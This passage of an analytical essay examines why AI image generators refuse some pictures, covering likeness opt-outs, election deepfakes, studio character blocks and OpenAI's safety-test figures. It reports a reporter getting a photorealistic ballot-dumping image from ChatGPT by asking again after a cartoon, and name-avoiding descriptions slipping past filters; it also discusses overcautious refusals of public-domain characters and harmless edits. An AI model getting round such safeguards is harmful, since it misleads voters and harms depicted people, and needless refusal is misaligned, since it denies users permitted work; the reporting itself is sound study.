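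The joint statement promised that "all artists, performers, and individuals" would have the right to decide whether and how others could simulate them. The signatories also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would make a similar right federal law. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, thanked OpenAI but said the policy "must be durable" and that the law should guarantee it.

He had reason to worry, because the promise applied only to Sora 2. Actors had to opt in before Sora could depict them, but OpenAI's published policy for ChatGPT still allowed pictures of actors who had not opted out. In March 2026, OpenAI relaxed Sora's rule for private people. Users could upload photographs of family and friends and turn them into videos after "attesting that they have consent", according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos and watermarked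 those that users shared, but it no longer required consent directly from the person in the photograph. It closed Sora a month later, about six months after the signing of the joint statement.

### The rule in late 2026

OpenAI's current usage policies forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", but they do not ban pictures of public figures outright. A picture breaks this rule only if the person has not consented and viewers could mistake it for real. An obvious caricature of a president needs no consent, while a realistic image of the president in handcuffs probably does, even if the user means it as a joke. Separate rules forbid impersonation and election interference.

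This rule depends on how viewers will interpret a picture, whereas DALL·E's depended on who was in it. The current rule allows more harmless pictures but is harder to enforce. A filter can fairly easily check a prompt for the name "Biden", but to apply the current rule it has to estimate whether strangers would mistake the picture for a photograph, without knowing where the user will post it or with what caption.

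The current status of the opt-out is less clear. OpenAI's system cards for its April and September image models both treat deepfakes of real people as policy violations, but neither mentions opting out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the index of its rules, did not list the page with the opt-out form, so a public figure who started there would not have found it. OpenAI may still accept requests, and the index may never have listed that page.

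### Google, Midjourney and xAI

Google's position depends on the product. Developers who use Google Cloud may encounter a filter for photorealistic images of celebrities. The consumer chatbot Gemini refuses to make some fake political images, but researchers who tested it in 2026 found that it refused them less often than before.

Midjourney's rules banned pictures for political campaigns or "to try to influence the outcome of an election", according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. In the center's tests, Midjourney still produced election disinformation 65% of the time, more than any other generator examined. However, those tests are more than two years old, and Midjourney has since released new models.

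xAI advertised Grok as "rebellious", and Grok produced the largest number of misleading pictures in NewsGuard's 2024 test. In August of that year, reporters who were testing Grok also asked ChatGPT for a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box. ChatGPT refused the ballot-box prompt because the picture could seem to promote election fraud, according to Michigan Public (2024).

### What an opt-out offers someone who is not famous

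An opt-out is easier to use for public figures who have representatives, even though its terms are the same for everyone. A person has to know that the company offers one, find the form, and repeat the process for every other generator. Film stars have agents to do this, and King's estate had a company that could negotiate a joint statement with OpenAI. A local councillor or a retired athlete may learn about the form only after a fake has appeared, if at all.

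An opt-out is also useful mainly to people the model can draw. OpenAI offered one because its generator can often depict a public figure from a written prompt alone. The model has probably never learned an ordinary schoolteacher's face, so it will invent one if a user types her name. Blocking her name would help her little, and it could interfere with requests involving other people who share it.

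The danger to private people comes from uploaded photographs. For an opt-out to cover uploads, OpenAI would have to compare each photograph with the faces of everyone who had objected. People who wanted to opt out would therefore have to give OpenAI a picture of their face, and many would reasonably refuse.

OpenAI's written rule is stricter for uploads than for names. Its 2025 policy page forbade users to edit pictures of "any real individual without their explicit consent". Taken literally, this would forbid a tourist to remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photo. The rule is also very hard to enforce, because the software receives a photo and an instruction but no evidence of consent. Asking users to state that they have consent, as Sora did in 2026, makes honest users reconsider and gives OpenAI grounds to ban dishonest ones, but it would not stop a teenager who wants to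 humiliate a classmate.

Private people get most of their protection from filters that block images based on what they contain, regardless of consent. These filters protect even people who don't know about them. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, OpenAI found that Sora 2 blocked 98.4% of forbidden sexual videos that used a real person's likeness, compared with 96.0% of those that did not. It wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless videos in the likeness category.

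OpenAI's rule for children worked in a similar way. When the GPT-4o generator launched, users could not edit realistic photographs of children. A classifier sorted the uploads, and OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. It recognised 97% of the photographs of children in a test set of nearly 4,000 pictures, but about a fifth of the pictures it labelled as realistic photographs of children were something else. Some young-looking adults therefore could not edit their own portraits. This is a real drawback, but a modest one compared with leaving parents to find a form to protect their child.

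Content filters have gaps too. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails* covers both OpenAI's response to King's family and reports of women who received AI-generated death threats made from their own photographs. One woman received a picture of herself hanging from a noose and another of herself on fire. A filter for graphic violence might block such a picture, or might misclassify it as a still from a horror film. The women had no arrangement like the King estate's, under which OpenAI blocks all videos of King.

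### Fabricated pictures in the 2026 midterms

Voters have an interest in these rules even when they are not depicted. In a Pew Research Center poll before the 2024 election, cited by Greene et al. (2025), 57% of Americans were very or extremely concerned that organisations would use AI to spread misleading information about it. These fears turned out to be exaggerated. Robinson writes in *Cuomo deepfaked himself you can too* that deepfakes did not play a large role, and OpenAI reported no evidence that influence operations had used its models to attract viral engagement around the US election. The generators' output has since become much more realistic, so 2024 offers only limited reassurance.

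Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI introduced an alternative to refusing requests for images that show election interference or might discourage voting. ChatGPT is supposed to draw a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that this should stop people from mistaking an imagined scene for "documentary evidence" while leaving room for social commentary.

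A reporter quickly got around ChatGPT's safeguard against election deepfakes. In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (2026), Pearl asked Gemini and ChatGPT for an image of security-camera footage showing someone dumping ballots in a church car park in Duluth, Minnesota. Gemini refused, and ChatGPT drew a cartoon, which it made photorealistic when Pearl asked. The safeguard evidently works some of the time, because ChatGPT had refused when a CNET reporter tried the same trick with a picture of immigration agents at a polling place. Pearl's request named nobody, so no opt-out or consent rule would have applied to it.

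Larger tests have produced conflicting results. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, repeated its spring tests of six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported real safety improvements at only one company. According to Pearl, that company was OpenAI, while Google's Gemini and Meta AI had made convincing fakes easier to create. Days later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator had produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

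These findings may be compatible. The cartoon rule covers interference with voting, and a fake photograph of a candidate in an embarrassing situation does not obviously fall under it. OpenAI may have improved its protection of the electoral process more than that of the candidates. On 4 December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders.

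NewsGuard's result is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own. In the political category of the September system card, the main model let through a forbidden picture in only 0.35% of cases. The two tests may have covered different versions of the generator, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.35% and NewsGuard's 80%. OpenAI's grader counted pictures that broke OpenAI's policy, whereas NewsGuard counted pictures that spread a false claim. If both counts are correct, OpenAI's grader is accepting many pictures that could mislead voters.

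Neither number measures how many voters saw such a picture or believed it. The tests show that users could get one easily, and the old DALL·E rule would have made that harder. In 2024 NewsGuard got only 2 misleading pictures out of 20 from DALL·E. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that allowing pictures of public figures made misleading ones easier to get.

OpenAI also tries to limit political misuse through its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which forbids anyone, not only official campaigns, from producing campaign messages at scale, fake endorsements or deceptive synthetic media. The company supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill against knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill would hold the people who spread a fake responsible and might do little to the company whose generator made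 it. That suits OpenAI, but there is also a principled case for it, because a distributor's purpose is usually easier to judge than a prompt.

### Satire, history and the estate's veto

If the filter worked, the DALL·E ban stopped people from making pictures of Trump, whether to deceive voters or to mock him. BGR thought losing the mockery hardly mattered, since people who could draw political cartoons had never needed ChatGPT. That is true of professional cartoonists, but it ignores people who have a political joke and can't draw. OpenAI's cartoon rule is a better way to address deception, because it lets them make the joke without making a plausible forgery. Josh Lawson, who leads OpenAI's election work, told CNET the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" (quoted in Pearl).

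Few viewers could have believed that a video of King robbing a shop was real. His family objected to the disrespect, and a cartoon of the same scene would not have satisfied them because it would have been just as disrespectful. His daughter, Bernice King, answered the free-speech argument by writing that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness" (quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez). PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* was similarly scornful of OpenAI for beginning its statement with a defence of free speech when the videos showed historical figures doing things they never did.

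King's family has a strong case against the videos that prompted the complaint. Some of them repeated racist stereotypes, which harm people beyond his family. Because King is dead, he cannot respond or record a cameo, and his children are the obvious people to speak for him.

OpenAI's pause covered every depiction of King, including respectful ones. A teacher could no longer generate a short reconstruction of the Montgomery bus boycott with him in it, just as other users could no longer generate videos of him shoplifting. OpenAI could have tried to block only the degrading videos, as it does with sexual and violent content. That would have required software that could detect disrespect, which is much vaguer than nudity, and a single embarrassing mistake would have put the company back in the news. A complete block was easier to carry out and to explain to King's estate.

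The veto also gives estates more control than the law does. California's rule on digital replicas of dead celebrities exempts satire, criticism and news, but OpenAI announced no such exceptions when it invited estates to opt out. An heir could opt out to stop a cruel joke, to protect income from licensed films, or to prevent unflattering but accurate depictions, and the user would get a refusal in each case.

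Family control over depictions matters most when the dead person held power. Bernice King pointed out that her father was not an elected official, which implies that families of presidents and senators have a weaker claim. That distinction is sensible, because voters and historians have good reasons to re-enact and ridicule what a government did, and a president's heirs have an interest in a flattering version. In its statement, OpenAI gave "public figures and their families" the same control whether or not the dead person had held office, so under those terms the Kennedys could have asked for the same block as the Kings.

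## Why are famous characters blocked on one generator and allowed on another?

Famous characters are blocked on some generators and allowed on others because their owners have made different demands of different companies and signed agreements with only some of them. The companies' filters also vary in strictness. Like King's estate, a character's owner can often persuade a company to block it. Batman, being fictional, has no dignity or income of his own to lose, so a refusal to draw him mainly protects his owner.

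In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) measured how much refusals vary between image generators. Most of the researchers work for Sony AI, which has a stake in the subject because its parent group owns a film studio. In March 2026 they sent 1,809 prompts to each of 14 image models, asking for 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Stability AI's commercial models each refused about 1% of the prompts, while Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50%. Three models that the researchers downloaded and ran themselves, including one from Stability AI and one from Black Forest Labs, refused none.

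Naming the subject made a refusal much more likely. Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject, and most of the named prompts they allowed were for logos. When a prompt only described the subject, the refusal rate averaged 7–8% across all the models. A user who is refused "Wonder Woman" may therefore still get a recognisable image of her by describing her costume.

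On average, the models refused superheroes and villains most often and logos least often. Copyright risk seems to explain this better than danger to the public, because a fake bank logo is more useful to a fraudster than a picture of Superman. Fake images can also harm celebrities, yet the models refused celebrities less often than superheroes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompts asked for ordinary depictions, which rarely hurt a celebrity, and some descriptions of superheroes may have set off filters for violence. OpenAI's older DALL·E 3 also went against the pattern by refusing logos most often.

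Comparing one generator's answers to the same request over time gives better evidence. If the answer changes, we can look for what happened in between.

### Sora 2 and the public domain

When OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, users could put a character in a video unless its owner had opted out, but living people had to opt in. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* calls the first days a "free-for-all". Users made pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, throwing Pikachus on a grill.

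The opt-out reversed the usual rule of copyright, under which an owner's silence does not count as permission. It also required every owner to notice the app and list the characters to block. On 3 October Altman announced in a blog post that owners would get more detailed control, closer to the opt-in for people, and could forbid the use of a character altogether. He also proposed sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used.

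404 Media reported that by the following week, users were struggling to generate anything without an error. The app now refused to generate Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. When the reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app returned a message that the video might break rules "concerning similarity to third-party content".

Nobody owns the Dracula of Bram Stoker's 1897 novel. The first Winnie-the-Pooh book has been free to use in the United States since 2022, and Steamboat Willie is in the public domain too. Unless the app had drawn a later, protected version, these refusals were mistakes, because no owner stood to lose anything.

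They are easy to explain, however. Disney's version of Pooh is still in copyright, and Universal's 1931 film of *Dracula* will be until the end of 2026. The prompt "Winnie the Pooh" does not specify a version, and a model's training data probably includes far more pictures of Disney's bear than of the one in the original book. OpenAI could have tried to steer the model toward the older designs, but blocking the name was simpler, and an annoyed user costs the company much less than a lawsuit from Disney.

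OpenAI acted much faster on characters than on the dead. It announced new rules for characters three days after the launch, and paused videos of King after sixteen. The two delays aren't strictly comparable, since the studios and King's estate may have complained at different times. But OpenAI had started with the same default for both, and in both cases it acted only after the launch had caused trouble.

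### Gemini before and after Disney's letter

In December 2025, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter telling it to "immediately cease" copying and displaying Disney's characters. Disney also demanded that Google stop training models on Disney's works, according to Haughton's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, an article on a news site for Disney theme park fans.

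Google took time to block Disney characters. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that its staff got pictures of them from Google's chatbot Gemini on 13 and 23 December. Haughton recounts that the Hollywood trade paper Deadline also got high-quality pictures of Yoda, Iron Man, Elsa from *Frozen* and Winnie-the-Pooh. By February, Gemini was refusing requests for Disney characters because of "concerns from third-party content providers".

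Android Authority found that Gemini refused to draw Disney characters even when the request was subtle, but still drew Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and NBCUniversal. Shrek is no safer for users or the public than Disney's Elsa. If Google had become worried about cartoon characters in general, it should have blocked both.

Gemini refused Haughton's requests for Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana, but readily drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck at Disney's parks. Expired copyright cannot fully explain the difference, because Donald, who first appeared in 1934, is still protected, as are later versions of Mickey. Google may have missed some names, or it may have been negotiating with Disney character by character. A partial block is an odd way to comply with a letter about all of Disney's characters, but it is even harder to explain as a safety measure.

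Disney also had a commercial reason to write when it did, because it was about to announce a licence with OpenAI that Android Authority describes as exclusive. An industry source cited by Haughton thought the letter might have been part of a plan to rein in other AI companies before that announcement. If so, Gemini's refusals protected the value of the new licence as well as the characters, since an exclusive right to draw Elsa is worth less if a rival can draw her without paying Disney.

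### What Disney licensed to OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a agreement that was to last three years and cover over 200 characters, including some from Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars*. The press release, quoted in Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026), called them "animated, masked, and creature characters". Users would be able to put the characters and their costumes, props, vehicles and settings in short Sora videos and ChatGPT images. Disney would also become a major customer of OpenAI.

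The licence excluded performers' likenesses and voices, which probably explains the phrase "masked, and creature". Darth Vader wears a mask and Yoda is a puppet or an animation, so OpenAI could show either without showing an actor's face. Han Solo looks like Harrison Ford, and owning the character does not automatically give Disney the right to license Ford's face. Hollywood's unions were "not impressed" by the agreement, according to Gizmodo.

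Disney agreed to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal used stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, instead of a cash licensing fee. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, called this a kind of "revenue-sharing" in an interview for Roytburg's *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (2025). Disney would profit as a shareholder if OpenAI found a way to make money from the characters.

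Sag also stressed that Disney was selling permission for OpenAI's output, not for its training. He thinks AI companies have a "very strong" case that they may train on copyrighted works without a licence, but that defence weakens once a model reproduces substantial parts of those works. On this account, OpenAI needed the licence to draw Darth Vader, regardless of how its model had learned what he looks like. The full contract is not public, as Brooklyn Law School notes, so outsiders cannot check which scenes Disney would have forbidden.

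The agreement lasted about three months. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora to simplify its product range, and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. The licence had also covered still pictures in ChatGPT, which OpenAI kept running, but Gizmodo reported that this part was cancelled too. Disney promised to "continue to engage with AI platforms", so it was still willing to let people generate its characters.

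### ByteDance and the studios

Something similar happened in 2026 with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Users posted many clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob on social media. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters, and Disney accused ByteDance of treating its characters like "free public domain clip art". By 16 February, ByteDance had promised safeguards against the use of famous characters and against celebrity deepfakes, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). DIGITIMES reported that ByteDance put the model's worldwide launch on hold in March.

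The Motion Picture Association had also sent a letter over a fake fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. In August it signed a memorandum of understanding with ByteDance (Knapp, 2026, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*). The agreement covers ByteDance's image and video models on TikTok, the editing app CapCut and the creative app Dreamina.

The studios' association had complained about a video of two real people, Cruise and Pitt, but the agreement it reached concerns existing films and television series. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, welcomed the agreement, calling copyright "a cornerstone of the film and television industry". The two actors may benefit if the same filters block their faces. But the association represents studios, and the companies disclosed few details, so we do not know how much the agreement protects actors, let alone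 people who have never appeared in a film.

### When an owner's permission changes the answer

Suppose Gemini makes a parent a birthday card with Elsa on it in December but refuses the same request in February. The picture is no more likely to frighten or deceive anyone than it was in December. The main change is that Disney has objected and Google has responded. The refusal therefore protects Disney's ownership, even if Google's staff describe the filter as part of their safety work.

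The licence supports the same conclusion. Disney's consent would have allowed OpenAI to draw Cinderella, but OpenAI lost that permission in March because it closed a video app. Losing it did not make pictures of Cinderella any more dangerous. By contrast, a sexual picture of the classmate would harm her whether or not a studio had licensed it.

An owner's letter is clearest as evidence when the picture shows only an invented character. Complaints from Bryan Cranston and King's family also changed what Sora would generate, but they concerned an injury to someone's dignity as well as a possible loss of income. Cranston could also have opted in, but that doesn't make his objection purely commercial, because a video that would be a joke with his consent can humiliate him without it.

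Sora's and Gemini's error messages both cited "third-party" content, which is more informative than the "our safety system" notice that appeared when OpenAI's image model blocked the Yoda meme. Users still couldn't tell who, if anyone, had objected, and in Dracula's case there may have been no objector.

### The case for protecting income

A rule that protects property can still prevent real harm. Artists and studios depend on income from their characters, and a company that sells subscriptions to an image generator that draws Darth Vader is making money from other people's work. If the studio loses sales or licensing fees as a result, refusing to draw the character reduces harm.

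Even Mark Lemley, a lawyer who represents Stability AI in a different copyright case and rejects the idea that AI is all plagiarism, accepts much of this. He told MLex that "generating an image of Darth Vader is likely to be infringing", and called cartoon characters "the toughest problem for AI companies" (*Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney*, 2025). Sag calls it the "Snoopy problem". It is hard to train a powerful model without some memorisation, and copyright protects a character in the abstract, so drawing Snoopy in a new pose does not avoid infringement. Sag says companies must either filter aggressively or make deals with the owners.

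Some images harm a studio much more than others. In *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, Radel-Cormann (2025) reports that the studios complained about Midjourney's response to prompts such as "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". A convincing fake film still could replace a picture that a magazine or poster company would otherwise license. The parent's birthday card costs the studio far less, if anything.

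Disney's agreement with OpenAI strengthens the studios' argument by showing that a company was willing to give something of value for permission to generate characters. Every free generator therefore takes something from a potential market for that permission. But the argument is partly circular, because this market exists only if the law or the filters stop people from generating characters without paying. The two sides disagree about whether people should have to pay when the image is for a private joke or a child's card.

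Animators at a studio usually work as employees, so the studio owns the characters they design. Blocking Elsa protects income that Disney may spend on future films and salaries, but that income does not necessarily go to the people who drew her. An illustrator who owns the rights to their own work benefits more directly when a generator blocks it.

Axel Scheffler drew the Gruffalo, the monster in a popular British picture book. He is considering legal action after seeing AI-generated pictures that show it in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*. His complaint is about control as well as money. He has spent decades drawing for small children, so it is understandable that he objects to pictures of the character at a beer festival.

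Scheffler does not have Disney's legal department, and he cannot offer an AI company 200 characters in exchange for shares. But filters also protect less famous subjects. Hoag and colleagues found that, on average, models refused well-known subjects only 1.2 times as often as less familiar ones. The models also produced recognisable pictures of the well-known subjects 1.7 times as often, probably because their training data included more pictures of them, so an obscure artist's best protection may be the model's inability to draw their characters well.

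### A living artist's style and a studio's style

OpenAI had a rule against imitating living artists from the launch of the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, so individual artists did not have to send it a letter. The rule went further than the law required, because American copyright law protects particular works and characters but not a general style.

Within days, people exposed a gap in this rule by flooding social media with family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI said that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted broader studio styles. Most fans associate the Ghibli look with Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist who co-founded the studio and directed many of its best-known films, but users could get that look by typing the studio's name instead of his.

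There are good reasons to treat a studio's style differently from an individual artist's. Hundreds of people contribute to a studio's films, and nobody should be able to own soft colours and round faces. A freelance illustrator may also lose commissions if clients can get the same look by typing the illustrator's name, while a studio can still sell films, which a picture generator can't replace. But the distinction protects Miyazaki's name more than his work, and whether a request is refused depends on which words the user happens to know.

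A company can get its characters blocked by sending a letter, and the law supports it. OpenAI's rule on style does almost the opposite, protecting individual artists but not companies. The legal risk from imitating style was small, so it is hard to see the rule as a response to that risk. OpenAI cited concerns in the creative community, which could mean sympathy for artists, a wish to avoid their anger, or both. Either way, illustrators whose names trigger a refusal may keep some work they would have lost to free imitations.

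The style rule would only partly help someone like Scheffler. A filter that recognises the name "Axel Scheffler" may not recognise "the Gruffalo", and a user who wants a picture of the monster at Oktoberfest has no reason to mention the illustrator. Copyright gives Scheffler a stronger claim over the Gruffalo than over his style, but a filter can enforce that claim only if it recognises the character.

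### Brand safety as a measure of failure

Owners also care about what their characters are shown doing. In advertising and licensing, brand safety means keeping a brand or character away from content that would damage its commercial image. In October 2026 the start-up VN.ai compared 15 popular image and video models on brand safety. *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* (2026), from the Russian film site Фильм Про, summarises the findings and links to Deadline's report.

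VN.ai checked whether the models reproduced film studios' characters and whether they put those characters in unsuitable situations, such as violence or drug use. Midjourney v8.1 did worst overall, with brand-safety failures on 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese model, failed in 55% of cases when it made a video from an uploaded picture. These rates are for different tasks, so they do not show that MiniMax's filters are weaker than Midjourney's.

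In VN.ai's test, all 15 models drew a protected character at least once when the user had not named it. This is easy to believe, because Hoag and colleagues also got recognisable characters, celebrities or logos from every model they tested. VN.ai also found that ByteDance's newer Seedance 2.5 had improved noticeably since the studios' letters. That suggests the letters worked, although ByteDance changed the model as well as the rules.

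The 37% is harder to interpret because Фильм Про gives neither the number of prompts nor their wording. If VN.ai asked for a cartoon hero taking drugs, the figure shows how often Midjourney produced the requested image. If VN.ai asked for the hero at a picnic and got drugs anyway, that would be a much more alarming fault, which users would want fixed as much as the studios would.

VN.ai also has a commercial interest in the result. Its parent company, ARCOS Labs (2026), promises in its launch announcement to "stand on the side of creators and rights holders". The company has given studios and talent agencies reports on how accurately AI models reproduce their characters and clients, and it is exploring trials with major studios. Studios have more reason to buy its services when generators fail more often. This is a good reason to want the prompts published, though it doesn't make the numbers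 wrong.

The founder, Nelson Chu, says the Ghibli pictures of March 2025 inspired the company. He attributes the failures to the fact that popular characters attract paying users. The studios' lawsuit against MiniMax gives his explanation some support. According to Bloomberg Government, the studios accuse MiniMax of advertising its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". A company that advertises this way has little reason to refuse the characters until an owner threatens to make allowing them expensive.

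Brand safety is an uneven measure of harm because it depends on who owns the characters. A bloody fight between two invented cartoon animals would not count as a failure in VN.ai's comparison, but the same fight between a studio's characters might. Batman hits people in his own films, so the studio cannot be objecting to violence alone. It wants to decide when and how he does it, and tarnishment law gives it much less control than that.

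The best argument for treating famous characters differently is that they attract young children. In 2017 journalists found large numbers of disturbing YouTube videos featuring Elsa, Spider-Man and other favourites, which small children had been watching because they recognised the characters. A picture of Elsa injecting drugs is more likely to reach a five-year-old than the same picture of an unknown woman, so blocking it could protect the child as well as Disney. The argument is weak for a villain from an adult horror film. A filter meant for children would therefore have to account for a character's likely audience, whereas a brand-safety filter only has to account for who the owner is and what the owner dislikes.

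## Which refusals protect the company's own name?

When Gemini refuses to draw Elsa, the refusal at least protects Disney. Other refused pictures, such as a mild joke about a saint, would injure no identifiable person and copy nobody's property, so the company behind the generator may be the only one with anything to lose. But that doesn't prove the company was protecting its name, because its filter may have made a mistake or its staff may have had an unpublished danger in mind. We need some evidence of why a refusal happened before we can call it reputational filtering.

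### Religious satire in OpenAI's safety tests

For its September 2026 system card, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to provoke forbidden pictures and reported the results in nine categories. A prompt could end in a harmless picture, a block, or a forbidden picture that reached the user. The main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, produced these results:

| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
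|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence / gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other (e.g., religious figures) | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

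A footnote describes "Other" as a collection of "long-tail", or less common, categories. Besides religious satire and fake or compromising depictions of real people, it includes religious figures, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and "image-based requests". Unlike a cartoon of Saint Peter asleep at the gates of heaven, a fake photograph of a married politician in a hotel bedroom could end a marriage or a career. OpenAI gives one set of figures for all of these, so we can't tell how many of the blocked requests were satire, and most may have been deepfakes.

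OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. They fit a set of about 900 prompts for "Other" and only 39 for extremism, so OpenAI tested "Other" heavily, whatever mixture of requests it contains. On that estimate, the safeguards blocked about 220 of the "Other" requests and let about 15 forbidden pictures through.

OpenAI also ran the prompts through a second new model, Flare, and through the older ChatGPT Images 2.0. In the "Other" category, Flare drew a harmless picture in 77.9% of cases, blocked 20.6% and let a forbidden picture through in 1.53%. The older model's figures were 72.3%, 25.6% and 2.08%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in how many forbidden pictures reached the user.

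The older model's results suggest that OpenAI had the rule before disclosing it. OpenAI's April system card for that model gave only overall totals and did not mention religious figures. But when OpenAI tested the April model's safeguards for the September card, they blocked about a quarter of the "Other" prompts. If those blocks included religious pictures, OpenAI was already enforcing a rule that the April card had left out.

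None of the nine categories covers copyright or trademarks. OpenAI's software cited "our safety system" when it blocked the Yoda meme, but OpenAI's published safety tests do not measure how well the software blocks famous characters, though OpenAI may test that separately. The published tests do include religious satire. This is modest evidence that the staff who designed them saw it as a matter of harm, because they could have kept the rule out of a public safety document if they had wanted only to avoid embarrassment.

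They did not explain the harm, however. OpenAI says it has moved its evaluations toward "real harmful-output risk" and away from checking pictures against a list of forbidden subjects. Under that approach, someone should be able to say what harm a mild cartoon of a saint might cause. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which has its own system card listed on the company's *Deployment safety* page, so the September figures no longer describe its newest model.

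### Joanne Jang on discomfort and harm

The closest thing to an inside account is Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written in March 2025 as OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator. Jang described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. This meant staff had to ask whether their discomfort reflected a real danger or only personal taste.

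The old refusal to make someone heavier failed this test, as did a refusal to "make this person's eyes look more Asian", which Jang criticised for the same reason.

A bully could request either edit to mock somebody, and another user could give the same instruction to make a drawing look more like themselves or their daughter. A blanket refusal therefore insults some of the people it might have been meant to protect, and a bully can still ruin a photograph in many other ways.

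Hate symbols are harder, because a swastika can threaten particular people. Someone might request a picture of a local synagogue with a swastika on it to send to the rabbi, and refusing could prevent harm. A history teacher might need the same symbol for a lesson on Nazi propaganda. Jang opposed a complete ban because it could "erase meaningful conversations", and said OpenAI was working on technical methods to recognise and refuse harmful uses. On this account, some refusals of swastikas reduce harm, but it is difficult to identify which requests to refuse.

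The essay is less informative about reputation. Jang attributes the refusals about eyes and weight to a lack of clear guidelines. If that is right, the model was being too cautious about harmless requests, and nobody at OpenAI had decided to shield the company from a controversy about body shape.

But staff can also be uncomfortable because they expect a scandal, a possibility that Jang's choice between personal taste and real harm leaves out. OpenAI had officially told them to care about scandals, since the version of the *Model Spec* that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February, about six weeks before the essay, already included the goal of protecting the company from reputational harm. Perhaps reputation played little part in the decisions Jang describes, or perhaps it was awkward to discuss in an essay celebrating a launch.

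Jang also defends the company's good faith. Jang expects people to see the looser rules as "OpenAI lowering its safety standards" but says this would be unfair to the team's research, debates and "genuine love & care for users and society". The essay includes a comparison by a colleague, Jason Kwon, of models to ships, which are safest in harbour but aren't made to stay there.

There is no reason to think this defence is insincere, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in it, because a generator that refuses less appeals more to users. Jang's criticism of the older refusals is better evidence, because it meant admitting that OpenAI's own model had refused requests for no good reason.

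Jang also argued that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. The category OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 fits badly with that principle, because anyone who decides that a joke about a saint is unacceptable is acting as an arbiter, unless the joke would endanger someone.

### Google's six months without people

Google made a much broader decision in February 2024, when it stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating any pictures of people, three weeks after launching the chatbot's image feature. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, reports that Gemini had inserted women or people of colour into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope, and had sometimes declined to depict white people. Google was responding to accusations of bias, which came from conservatives in particular.

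Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for a picture of footballers may not want them all to look alike. But it had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those with a particular historical setting. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and begun refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

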